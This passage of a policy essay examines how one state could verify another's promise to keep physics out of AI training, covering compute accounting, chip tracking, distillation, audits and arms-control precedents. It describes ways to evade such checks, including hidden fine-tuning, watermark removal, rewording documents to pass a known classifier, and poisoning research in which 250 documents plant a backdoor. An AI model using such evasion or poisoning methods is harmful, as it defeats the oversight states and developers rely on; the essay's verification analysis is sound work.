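chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. It ranges from below 1% to about 90%, and around 50% is common in training. Suppose A's 100,000 chips ran for 100 days, or 240 million chip-hours, and B assumes 50% utilisation. If A's engineers had secretly reached 55%, the declared run would have needed only about 218 million chip-hours. A would have had about 22 million left over, which is what about 9,000 chips provide in 100 days. B could assume a higher figure to be safe, but then an honest A that reached only 50% couldn't explain all its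 hours.

B can narrow the gap by comparing the pattern of power use with what the declared job should produce. But accurately declared runs vary too. While training Llama 3, Meta noticed that training speed changed by 1–2% with the time of day. B would learn more from devices that record the data passing between chips, though full coverage would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips.

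B could find unknown data centres by tracking chips from the factory. A would register every chip's location and owner, and inspectors would ask to see a random selection. If A has 4 million registered chips and has diverted 10,000 of them to a secret site, inspectors who ask for 1,200 have about a 95% chance of picking at least one that A can't produce. If A has diverted only 100, they need to ask for about 120,000 to have the same chance. This works however widely A scatters the chips, but it is harder to apply to chips that A bought before the register began.

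MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about Scher and Thiergart's review, describes how to check a chip's location remotely. The chip responds to signals from several servers, and the delays show roughly how far it is from each one. But an attacker who extracted the chip's secret key could have another machine respond from the expected location. Inspectors could start visiting data centres to count chips and set up cameras almost immediately, because this requires no new technology.

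Looking for the buildings themselves is less reliable. Satellites can detect heat and construction work, but A could build underground or underwater, or split a training run among many small sites. Still, A would need people to build a hidden site, and one of them might talk. An underwater data centre, for example, might require staff from one of the few companies with experience of building them.

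Someone working on a hidden model could tell B about it, which is more likely when the team is large. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, not including Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 0.5% chance (an invented figure) of telling B about a forbidden project, there would be a 76% chance that at least one would. With a team of 20, the chance would be under 10%. To protect informants, A could agree to send its staff regularly to an office that B secures, with every visit the same length so that A couldn't tell who had talked. But A could pick a small, loyal team, and the team can shrink further as AI takes over more of the engineering.

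Baker and colleagues think states could eventually rely on six largely independent kinds of evidence. Three come from hardware: security features in the chips, taps on the connections between them, and sensors around them. The others come from whistleblowers, interviews and espionage. States could use these human sources with little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work against a government determined to keep a secret. A state could probably evade the hardware methods until researchers make substantial progress on them.

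Even a complete system would be designed to detect projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Baker and colleagues consider a rule about 90% of a leading model's training data to be within its scope. A rule about 100% of the data, such as a promise to exclude physics, may not be, because A could break it with a small amount of computing.

### Content added later

Adding a subject to a finished model is one such small job. The number of operations needed for training is roughly

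6 × parameters × tokens

so for a given model the cost depends on how much text it reads. The original run has to teach the model language, mathematics, programming and everything else, while a later run only has to supply what is missing. A could add three billion tokens of physics in 22 minutes with all 100,000 chips from the imagined run, or in a day and a half with 1,000 of them. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted relearning from a tenth as much text, so this might or might not be enough. But A could repeat the exercise 600 times within the 22 million chip-hours that B's meters might miss.

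Military researchers already adapt finished models in this way. Pomfret and Pang report in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* that a team including members of two institutes under China's Academy of Military Science started from an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, which Meta had released to the public. The team trained it further on 100,000 records of military dialogue and hoped to use it later for strategic planning and simulation training. If each record had 1,000 tokens, that would be 100 million tokens, whereas developers train most large models on trillions. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called the records "a drop in the ocean" and questioned what the team had achieved with them. Reuters could not confirm the model's abilities, so the case shows that a military can try this with little data, but not how well it works.

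Patell and Guest raise the same problem for models that refuse dangerous requests. Because a little further training can undo the refusals, A might have to show that nobody has altered the model since B checked it. B could fingerprint the audited weights and compare them with the copies A is using. But A may run thousands of copies in ministries, laboratories and military bases, and B would have to check all of them. A could also leave the weights unchanged and load a small add-on trained on physics alongside them. The fingerprint therefore has to cover everything the chips load.

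MIRI thinks monitoring every copy of a model is difficult but may be possible if developers can keep the weights secure in a small number of data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest that security features in the chips, or taps on their connections, might confirm that the weights stay encrypted except on approved chips. A would have to encrypt the weights from the start of training, because a single unencrypted copy saved during training would defeat the scheme. Another option is to lock chips into small groups that are impractical for large training runs. This would make it hard for A to train a new model on them, but perhaps not to train an old one on a few billion more tokens.

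A may not need to retrain the model, since even a filtered model can use text it wasn't trained on if that text is in its prompt. A database of physics papers or a web search tool could supply the text automatically. B would therefore also need a promise from A about how the model is used, and would have to inspect the databases, the search tools and at least a sample of the prompts. Storing the text for inspection would add little cost. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping a month's text costs on the order of 0.01% as much as processing it with a large model.

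War games make it hard to separate using a model from training it. The Decoder, citing Reuters, says researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that a system based on DeepSeek, a Chinese general-purpose model, could analyse 10,000 combat scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take a conventional planning team 48 hours. The exclusion would let A do this with scenarios about B. But if A saved the best plans and used them in the next round of training, it would be training the model against B. The inspectors would therefore have to track what A does with the model's output.

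### Knowledge passed on by another model

A model's output can also train a different model. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". If the developer can see the probability *q*(*w*) that the teacher gives to each possible next token *w*, it adjusts the student's own probabilities *p*(*w*) to make this sum small:

−Σ *q*(*w*) log *p*(*w*)

Suppose the teacher gives "neutron" a 70% probability of being the next word and "proton" 20%. The student learns from both figures, whereas an ordinary document contains only the word that came next. Developers who can see only the teacher's answers train on those as if they were ordinary text. A could therefore train a secret model on every physics paper, have it write lessons, and train the declared model on those lessons, so that the declared model's corpus contained no physics papers.

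Distillation is a common and mostly legitimate way to make small, cheap models, but it also lets developers copy abilities from a rival. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and reported in July 2026 that military researchers had used the outputs of American models to train their own. NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI* carries the full report. Members of one Chinese army unit considered outside models unsuitable for classified material and wanted a model that could run entirely inside military networks. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries.

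Much of the research behind the report came from the Jamestown Foundation in Washington. Its analyst, Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, describes what is evidently the same paper. The team found no significant difference between the summaries of the two models in accuracy, completeness or concision. (Reuters calls the unit an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit. Cheung thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, because that force's unit numbers begin with 96.)

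These researchers copied a narrow skill, summarising code, from a model they did not control. That skill is very different from physics, and Cheung says distillation's role in Chinese AI is "not decisive". He adds that such papers appear one to two years after the work, so they describe experiments on models from 2023 and 2024. Trevor Koverko, who co-founded an AI data company, told Reuters that distilled models remain less capable than their teachers and pick up only selected abilities. This would not reassure B much, because the selected abilities could include the ones an exclusion is meant to keep out.

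Some companies say rivals have copied their models on a much larger scale. Open Magazine's *Anthropic Alleges Massive AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms Amid Pentagon Tensions* quotes Anthropic as saying that Chinese laboratories created over 24,000 fraudulent accounts and held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, that is 16 billion tokens, or 400 times as much text as the nuclear papers in Roland and colleagues' experiment. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic later accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. China rejects the American accusations and says US firms have done similar things.

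If the teacher belonged to a company in B, that company could search its own records for suspicious questions about physics. It could also watermark its model's text with a statistical pattern that may carry over into a student trained on that text. But Cheung found a paper by researchers affiliated with the Chinese military on removing watermarks while keeping what the student has learned. If the teacher were A's own secret model, B would have no records to search, and A would have no reason to add a watermark.

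B would do better to ask where each piece of synthetic text came from. Baker and colleagues suggest that a developer could provide the program that generated it. B could then insist that the model behind that program pass the same audit, as well as any model whose output it was trained on. Since B's inspectors would also have the synthetic text itself, they could run a physics classifier over it. A would find it harder to show the origin of text from the open web, some of which is unlabelled AI output.

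### Models that help build their successors

An audited model could also help A build a model that breaks the promise. It might know no physics but be very good at writing training code, designing experiments and finding faster algorithms, and A could use it to train a successor on everything, including the physics papers. Patell and Guest call this the succession problem. Their possible solution is a model that helps with AI development only if the next model will carry the same guarantee, including this limit on helping to build further models.

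Every model in the chain would have to pass the guarantee on intact. If each had a 95% chance of doing so, the guarantee would have only about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations. Patell and Guest expect the mechanism to be extremely hard to build, since developers can't yet reliably control how even one model behaves. They also think it would be dangerous. Developers may need to change a model's goals to prevent accidents, and this mechanism would resist such changes. Someone could also use it to make bad principles permanent.

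B could instead audit each successor as it audited the first model. Even if the old model helped, A would still need chips to train the new one, and B would be counting chips. But that help might reduce the number A needed. If better algorithms halved that number every year, a secret cluster of 1,000 chips could do after three years what takes 8,000 today. Baker and colleagues expect violations to become easier in any case as chips and algorithms improve. They doubt that verification can keep a particular ability out of reach indefinitely, and think its role is to give states time to understand new abilities and prepare defences.

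### How often B would have to look

Baker and colleagues leave the frequency of checks for the parties to choose. How often B needs to look depends on how long a violation takes. If inspectors arrive at random times, on average λ times a year, and a forbidden training run lasts *t* years, the chance that at least one visit falls during the run is

1 − e^(−λ*t*)

| Average number of visits a year | Four-month training run | Addition that takes a day and a half |
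|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74% | 2% |
| 12 | 98% | 5% |
| 52 | over 99% | 19% |

These are the best results B could hope for, because they assume the inspectors visit the right building and recognise what they see. Monthly visits at random times would probably catch the training of a large new model at a known site. But even weekly visits would usually miss a short round of extra training on an existing model, and A could shorten that round further by using more chips. Afterwards, A could store the altered weights on a few disks and keep running the clean version until it needed the altered one.

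A sensible schedule would therefore depend more on events than on fixed dates. A would fingerprint its corpus before each declared training run, and B would audit every new model before A used it. Any further training, new database or new search tool would require another check. Between these checks, inspectors would visit at random to count chips and look for undeclared work.

Cameras, electricity meters and taps on the chips' connections would continuously record what happened between visits, and inspectors would read the records on site, as they do at nuclear facilities. They could then discover a short violation weeks later, and would use the visits partly to check that nobody had tampered with the equipment. B could also have A's programs stored securely and examine them again when B's methods improved, which might deter A from relying on a trick that only today's methods would miss.

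But a day and a half on 1,000 chips is 36,000 chip-hours, about 0.015% of what A's 100,000 chips provide in 100 days. Power meters can't distinguish that from the normal variation in an honest run's power use. B would need complete and trustworthy records from the chips themselves, or a tap on every connection, and neither is ready. Until one is, frequent audits could make it risky for A to train a large new model in a known data centre, but B would have to assume that A could teach an audited model some physics whenever it wanted.

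## What would a state reveal by opening its data and programs?

Complete records from the chips would help B catch small violations, but they would also show B nearly everything else A does with its computers. Searching A's corpus and reading its training programs have the same drawback. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group that studies how states could verify AI agreements, observes that a scheme suitable for road-traffic statistics may be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula. A's corpus and programs could contain anything from public web pages to war plans.

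### How A builds its models

Much of a commercial corpus comes from the public web, so B could collect that part for itself. It would learn more from A's choices: which pages A kept, how much code and mathematics it mixed in, and how often it repeated the best documents. Developers make these choices by training and comparing many smaller models, which is slow and expensive.

The inspectors would learn the mixture even if they weren't looking for it. If a share *q* of A's documents are of some kind, a random sample of *n* documents will usually (19 times out of 20) give that share to within about

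2√(*q*(1 − *q*) / *n*)

B would learn A's recipe well before it got any useful assurance. Suppose a fifth of the documents are computer code. Inspectors who sampled the 60,000 random documents needed to rule out a million physics papers would also learn the share of code to within 0.3 percentage points. With a sample of 1,000, they would learn it to within 2.5 points, but even if all 1,000 documents were clean, they couldn't rule out a library of fewer than about 60 million physics papers.

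The training programs would reveal more. A's reward function for programming tasks, for example, might show how to give partial credit to unfinished software without teaching the model to cheat. A's engineers might have spent months getting this right, and a competent visitor could remember the idea without copying any code.

### Intelligence and war plans

If A's government trained the model, or added to its training, the corpus might include secret material. Suppose A used messages intercepted from B's defence ministry to teach the model to analyse such messages. An inspector who found one could work out which of B's cables A was tapping, and B would stop using that cable. A would want to remove the intercepts before the inspection. But then B would have to accept that part of the corpus was off limits, and A could hide its physics reports there.

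Simulators pose a similar problem, even when the simulated enemy is a third country. The agreement lets A train its model in a simulated war against country C, but B's inspectors have to inspect the simulator to check that C isn't B under another name. They would also see the range of A's missiles, how many flights its aircraft can make in a day and how many weeks its ammunition will last. A has good reason to use the real figures, because a model trained on false ones learns bad plans.

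The scoring rule might reveal A's doctrine. If the program subtracts one point for a lost aircraft and 40 for a lost destroyer, B learns how A values a destroyer relative to an aircraft. If the program ends the game in defeat after 10,000 casualties, B learns roughly how many casualties A's planners expect their government to tolerate. Country C would also be very interested in the rule, particularly if it considers itself A's ally, because the rule might suggest otherwise.

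### Other people's data

A corpus also contains information about people who never agreed to share it with a foreign government. Web pages include names, addresses and old disputes, and some developers train on their users' conversations. An index that finds a phrase in less than a second would let B's intelligence service search for every diplomat and weapons scientist in A, perhaps alongside words such as "debt" or "divorce". B could use the results to recruit or blackmail them.

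Copyrighted works create a legal risk for whoever trained the model. Publishers have had to sue to search OpenAI's data, and B could give them a list of pirated books its inspectors found. Inspectors might also find material that is worse than embarrassing. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, note that researchers found child sexual abuse material in a widely used set of training images. The public knows this only because outsiders could examine the set.

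### Copying the model or corrupting the next one

The protocol of Choi and colleagues requires A to hand over its data, code and checkpoints to check that the corpus produced the model. The last checkpoint is the finished model, so if B could take these files away, it would have the model without needing to copy A's methods.

Even without the weights, B could learn how to tamper with A's future models. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting AI systems from sabotage, recommends that developers keep their data filters secret, because an attacker who knows how a filter works can more easily write harmful text that gets past it. In the report's fictional opening scenario, Chinese operatives reverse-engineer an American company's filters and fill public code repositories with text that the filters miss. The company's next coding model then puts security holes in American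 software.

Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents, about 287,000 tokens at 1,150 tokens each, were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. If a filter removed 99.9% of such text, the attacker would have to plant a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens. An attacker who had read the filter and could write text that always passed would again need only 250 documents. An audit of training programs would have to include those filters, so B would be asking to read the code that Banerjee and Aarne want A to hide. B could use what it learned without breaking the agreement, by posting the documents on the open web and waiting for A to collect them.

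### What the exclusion list gives away

B would reveal things too, starting with its list of what A must leave out. If B asked A to exclude research on how low-frequency sound travels through cold, shallow water, A's navy could guess where B's submarines hide. If B wanted the ban on war games to mention the blockade of a particular port, A would learn which port B considered most vital.

B could disguise its fears by asking for more than it needs, such as all of oceanography, but A would then lose more civilian science and demand more in return. A would also reveal information by haggling. If it readily gave up papers on missile defence but fought to keep those on electromagnetic pulses, B would want to know why. The two sides could reveal all this and still fail to reach an agreement.

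### Why arms control is rare

States often refuse inspections that might benefit both sides. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that they do so because access that lets a rival check compliance also tends to expose weaknesses the rival could exploit. They call this the transparency–security trade-off and express it in a model of two states bargaining.

In the terms used here, A can try to cheat at a cost *k*, and has a chance *a* of succeeding in each round. If it fails, B still detects the attempt with probability *τ*. Let *G* be what A gains by succeeding, compared with being punished, and *S* the most B can offer A for keeping the deal. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, A keeps its word if

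[*a* + *τ*(1 − *a*)] *S* ≥ *aG* − *k*

The left side is the reward that A can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. In an invented example where *a* is 10%, *S* is 2, *k* is 0.2 and *G* is 10, B has to detect at least 33% of failed attempts. If *G* doubles to 20, B has to detect 89%. B would therefore have to watch A very closely if A expected AI to bring it a decisive advantage.

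This sets a lower limit on how open A must be. There is also an upper limit, because the more B sees, the better it would do in a war or an arms race. At some point B would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if the lower limit is below the upper one. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always find a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

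"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" supports its theory with cases that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but went on obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured the world, and this failure contributed to the invasion of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which governments could count by spying.

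For a training corpus, Coe and Vaynman would ask which other secrets are "colocated" with what B wants to check. By their reasoning, the danger is fairly mild if the sites belong to civilian firms with no part in national security, in a country with a free press. A company's collection of web pages nearly fits that description, and a defence ministry's simulators are furthest from it. But the line between civilian and national security work is becoming less clear. In November 2024 Anthropic announced that it had put a Claude model in a top-secret environment so that the US nuclear weapons agency could help assess the model's risks.

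The theory also implies that an agreement to hold no nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because cheating would change the balance of power more. Excluding data from training also sets the limit at zero, but it doesn't need such close monitoring, because one stray physics paper changes almost nothing, unlike a country's first bomb. The two states could write "none" in the agreement and privately accept monitoring that would detect only a collection of papers large enough to be useful.

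Two of the model's assumptions are too optimistic for AI. In the model, everyone learns at once when a cheater succeeds, but A could keep a new ability secret. B's monitoring in the model also never raises a false alarm, but a classifier might raise millions. Somebody has to examine the flagged documents, so an honest A would have to expose much more of its corpus than it does in the model.

### The "dead zone"

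*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies technologies by how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and by how widely armies and the civilian economy use them. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and they learn more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe applied this classification to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves.

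| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses look different | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles since 1970 | States can agree if they limit inspectors' access, as with warships |
| Military and civilian uses look alike | States can agree if they accept close inspection, as with nuclear fuel | The "dead zone", as with drones and cyber weapons |

Almost every attempt to control a technology in the dead zone failed. Anti-satellite weapons are the main example. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with it to sabotage it, and the Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that many systems built for other purposes could attack satellites, so nobody could verify a complete ban. Inspections might have helped tell the uses apart, but the administration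 thought they could reveal too much about American military and civilian work in space.

Nuclear power is just as hard to tell from a weapons programme, but it is isolated from most other activities. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviets would use international inspectors for industrial espionage. They accepted inspections anyway, partly because Moscow would see that West Germany wasn't building a bomb and would have less reason to attack. A would be offering B a very similar bargain.

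Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone in their chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. They argue that inspectors of a general-purpose model would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and the developer's plans for using it, and that the harm to security would inevitably outweigh the benefit. They reject an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, because nuclear inspections put less of a country's security at risk, since visiting a nuclear power station reveals little about its conventional forces.

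That verdict concerns AI as a whole, and it fits particular kinds of training data less well. A paper on shock waves could help a mining engineer or a warhead designer, so B can't tell from the paper what A wants it for. But a physics exclusion bans the paper whatever its purpose, so B only has to find it, though A loses the civilian uses. A war game against B with a realistic map and forces has no obvious civilian use, so it is fairly easy to recognise. But A may keep it beside other military secrets that an inspection could expose, which makes it more like warships than drones.

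There is also less historical evidence about data than about weapons. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that are only components of weapons or make them work better, and training data would presumably have been among them. They say that most of these technologies would belong in the dead zone and that no agreement limits any of them, but also that states had little to gain from limiting them. The lack of past agreements therefore doesn't show that states would refuse an audit of training data if they thought it might prevent a war.

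### How suspicion feeds on itself

The trade-off may get worse as the two sides negotiate. In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. Daley (*Proving the Negative*, 2026) uses this episode to argue that fear of spying, limits on access and demands for more proof could reinforce one another in an AI agreement.

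Suppose A fears for its secrets and shows B's inspectors only 60,000 documents. The inspectors find no physics, but hawks in B's parliament point out that A could still have a library of 1,000 warhead papers. They may sincerely worry about this, or they may want to end the agreement. Either way, B asks for the 60 million documents it would need to rule out a library that small. This looks to A like the espionage it feared, so it restricts access further, and B has even less evidence to show its sceptics.

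Science can't settle how much doubt is acceptable. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes how opponents of a test ban argued that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The technique was real, but they assumed that everything would go well for the cheater. Supporters stressed how hard it would be and what would happen to a country that was caught. Opponents of a data audit could similarly argue that a state might hide physics in cookery pages or in text that looks like puzzles, and assume that the hiding would work.

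AI also makes inspections more revealing. Daley points out that even summary reports of chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combines the reports with satellite pictures and hiring records. A would also have to consider what B's future systems might extract from anything B kept. A may therefore become less willing to be inspected as tools for finding violations improve.

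Daley's example is an agreement to declare large training runs, which inspectors could check mainly from chips and records of their use. A data audit would expose more, because B would be checking the text itself. But the cycle isn't inevitable. Coe and Vaynman found that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles once they judged the risk to their other secrets to be mild. Daley thinks negotiators could slow the cycle by testing what each method detects and what it leaks before governments harden their positions, though he doesn't expect them to stop it altogether.

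### How closely companies guard their data

Developers already resist requests from their own governments and customers for much less information than B would want. The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model there to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In the European Commission's template, developers must list the main datasets and, if they gathered text from the web, generally the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content, which could easily leave out a small physics archive.

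The duty took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. Before the end of that month, its AI Office had sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was reviewing companies' replies and had also written to Chinese firms. The requests don't prove that anyone broke the law. Models on the market before August 2025 have extra time to comply, and some companies may have just been slow.

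California's law, AB 2013, has applied since January 2026. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) notes that developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets covering twelve topics. The law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works. Three days before it took effect, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and said its datasets were "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

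A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, but he did not decide whether the law was constitutional (Jones Walker, *When Courts Become the Regulator*, 2026). xAI appealed, and the appeal judges seemed sceptical of its case at a hearing on November 18 (Atkins, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, 2026). They had published no decision by November 28 (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

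Supporters of the law think xAI is exaggerating. Whitmer and Rashkovich compare the summary to the ingredients list on a food label, and note that the law doesn't require source code or model weights. Other companies have been less combative. Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a campaign group's guide to the case. But B would want the full data and programs, and companies that accept publishing a summary might well fight that.

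An audit would be safer than a public summary in one respect, because A and B could agree to keep the inspectors' findings secret, while every competitor can read a summary posted online. How much this helps depends on whether B's government would pass the findings to B's AI companies.

### Who owns the data

The US government could not simply offer B the data, because most of it belongs to companies. Mueller, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, notes that several private firms control most American AI and that the government has limited influence over them.

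The xAI case suggests what could happen if Washington tried to force companies to open their data and code. According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, one of xAI's claims rests on the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. The Supreme Court held in 1984, in a case about pesticide data, that trade secrets can count as property. xAI's claim has not succeeded so far, but it concerns only a summary of training data. A company would have a much stronger complaint if Washington made it open its entire corpus and code to Chinese inspectors. The government might have to pay the companies, get a new law through Congress, or make inspection a condition of its contracts.

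The companies may not be free to agree to an audit either. They license some of their text from publishers, whose contracts might forbid them to show it to anyone else. CAIDP, a campaign group, objects that xAI obtained from other people the personal data and copyrighted works it claims as its own trade secret. Those people might object to an audit even if xAI didn't.

Companies have influenced arms control before. Vaynman and Volpe report that, during negotiations for the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, chemical firms pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. AI companies would probably ask for similar limits. A government that ran its own AI laboratories could open them without any company's consent, but by Coe and Vaynman's reasoning it would also risk exposing more military secrets.

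## Can the data be checked without being shown?

An arrangement known as managed access gave the chemical firms much of what they wanted. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can demand an inspection at short notice. The host has to let the inspectors in, but it may first clear away sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. It can have the inspectors pick a few buildings at random instead of touring them all. It can also limit their chemical tests to whether a sample contains substances on the convention's lists, so that they don't learn trade secrets such as the formula for a new paint. If the host withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' doubts in another way.

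A and B could adapt the restricted chemical test to text. A program would search A's corpus without showing it to anyone and report only whether it found physics. Both states would have to trust the program, the computers that ran it and whoever settled the doubtful cases.

### What arms control has tried

Managed access is a less encouraging precedent than it looks, because no member demanded one of these short-notice inspections in the convention's first 25 years. It also works better for factories than for files. A host can cover a control panel without hiding a nerve gas plant, but if A covers a thousandth of its corpus, the covered part could contain 20 million physics papers. The lists are also easier to write for chemicals than for training data. Uppsala University researchers point out that sarin has no civilian use, while a cluster of AI chips can train medical models. Most physics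 papers, like the chips, have civilian uses.

Nuclear inspectors face a problem closer to B's. A warhead gives off gamma rays, and B's physicists could learn a good deal about how A builds its bombs from the exact pattern of their energies, but B needs to know only whether the object is a warhead. Engineers have therefore built information barriers, sealed instruments that take the full measurement but show the inspector only a pass or a fail. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes two. CIVET runs jointly developed software on hardware simple enough to inspect completely, and TRIS uses custom hardware to analyse a compressed version of the radiation spectrum.

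Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes that arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronic systems that both sides could trust, and failed at anything beyond extremely simple chips. Searching a corpus takes far more computing than reading a spectrum and produces far more errors. An instrument that wrongly fails one warhead in a thousand would be useful, but a classifier with the same error rate would raise 20 million false alarms on a clean corpus, so a simple pass-or-fail test would always return a fail.

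By contrast, the START treaty of 1991 required the two sides to hand over raw data. Missiles under test broadcast telemetry, such as measurements of acceleration, from which the other side could work out how much a missile could carry and how many warheads it released. START largely banned encrypting these broadcasts and required each side to give the other recordings of them, along with the information needed to interpret them. New START, signed in 2010, reduced the exchange to at most five launches a year.

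So rivals will sometimes share raw military data, if both do it and the data cover one narrow subject. The recipient could also check a recording against whatever its own ships and aircraft had picked up. B can't intercept A's corpus in the same way, and the corpus could contain almost anything. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) draws lessons from three types of nuclear agreement, particularly for AI development that relies on thousands of chips. Chips are easier to check than data because inspectors can count them much as they count missiles.

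### Protected hardware

Commercial chips already offer something like an information barrier. In confidential computing, a chip encrypts the data it is working on, so even the machine's owner can't read them, and signs a statement of which program it ran. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The participants inspected code together and ran it on private data from more than one organisation, without revealing the data to each other. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use this method at scale now. One of his examples is a developer showing that its training data contain no dangerous knowledge, which is nearly the audit B wants.

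But he recommends it only for work of low to medium sensitivity, such as commercial models. The chips' designers weren't trying to keep out the United States or China, and he thinks it might be foolhardy to bet that the chips would. The UN's scientific advisers also doubt that the technology would withstand every attack a state could mount. They suggest that rivals could build and guard a neutral data centre together.

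Harack, Trager and colleagues worked this idea out in *Verification for International AI Governance* in July 2025. Simple devices in A's ordinary data centres would record fingerprints of what the chips did. A would later bring the matching data to a mutually verified data centre, where B's tests would run on the data without B seeing them. They assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for their most secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that. They concluded that states can't verify rules about data centre computing today but could within a few years of serious effort. Other experts are less sure. When the UN's advisers asked them about building verification into AI hardware, their estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

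### One audit from start to finish

Suppose A has assembled its corpus and sent B a fingerprint of it, but has not started training. Three groups of computers, not connected to any network, are in a guarded room at A's data centre. A supplied one group, B another, and a third country the last. Cankaya proposed roughly this arrangement in June 2026, in a working draft in which he asks readers to find mistakes. He designed it mainly to check what AI chips have been doing, but he hopes it could also check what kind of data a model was or wasn't trained on.

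Cankaya advises against even trying to build a chip that two rivals would both accept, because researchers have shown that someone in a chip factory can sabotage a chip by altering traces of chemicals in the silicon, without changing the visible circuit. Instead, each state trusts its own computers and doesn't have to trust the other's. The only parts both must trust are simple optical ones. The most important is a splitter made of two glass fibres fused together, which copies a beam of light. It has no electronics in which to hide anything, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope.

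A sends its documents into the room, and splitters copy them to all three groups. Each group hashes the documents and checks the result against the fingerprint that B already holds. The three groups then run the same search program and compare answers. Nothing leaves the room unless the answers are identical.

If they are, the answer passes through a gateway that A controls. The gateway converts the light into an electrical signal and back, then sends it on after a random delay, so that B's machines can't hide a message in the flicker or timing of the beam. B has no reason to trust A's gateway, so another splitter gives B's machines a copy of the gateway's output. Afterwards the operators could wipe the computers by filling their memory with random numbers. They would then ask for some of the numbers back to check that the computers still hold them all, and so have no space left for A's documents.

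The room might have to be large. Cankaya imagines it holding as few as three racks of servers, but his design tests only random samples. With 100 mid-range chips in each group, a classifier as fast as the one in *TaxCE* would take 83 days to read 20 billion documents.

The program would then raise its 20 million false alarms, but because A hasn't started training, it can delete the flagged documents. The room releases the hashes of these documents, which A can match to its own files and B can't read. (A should add a random number to each document before hashing it. Otherwise B could hash its own diplomatic cables and look for them in the list.) After deleting everything flagged, A makes a new fingerprint and runs the audit again, and this time the program finds nothing. A would lose 0.1% of its corpus, mostly in subjects close to physics, such as chemistry and engineering. After training,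 deleting documents would no longer help, and the two states would have to argue about them.

### Who writes the program

The two states could write the classifier together and both read every line. CIVET worked this way, and Harack sees it as a great advantage over human inspectors, since both sides can check that a program keeps and transmits nothing beyond what the job requires. But if A can read the classifier, it can also reword its warhead papers until they pass.

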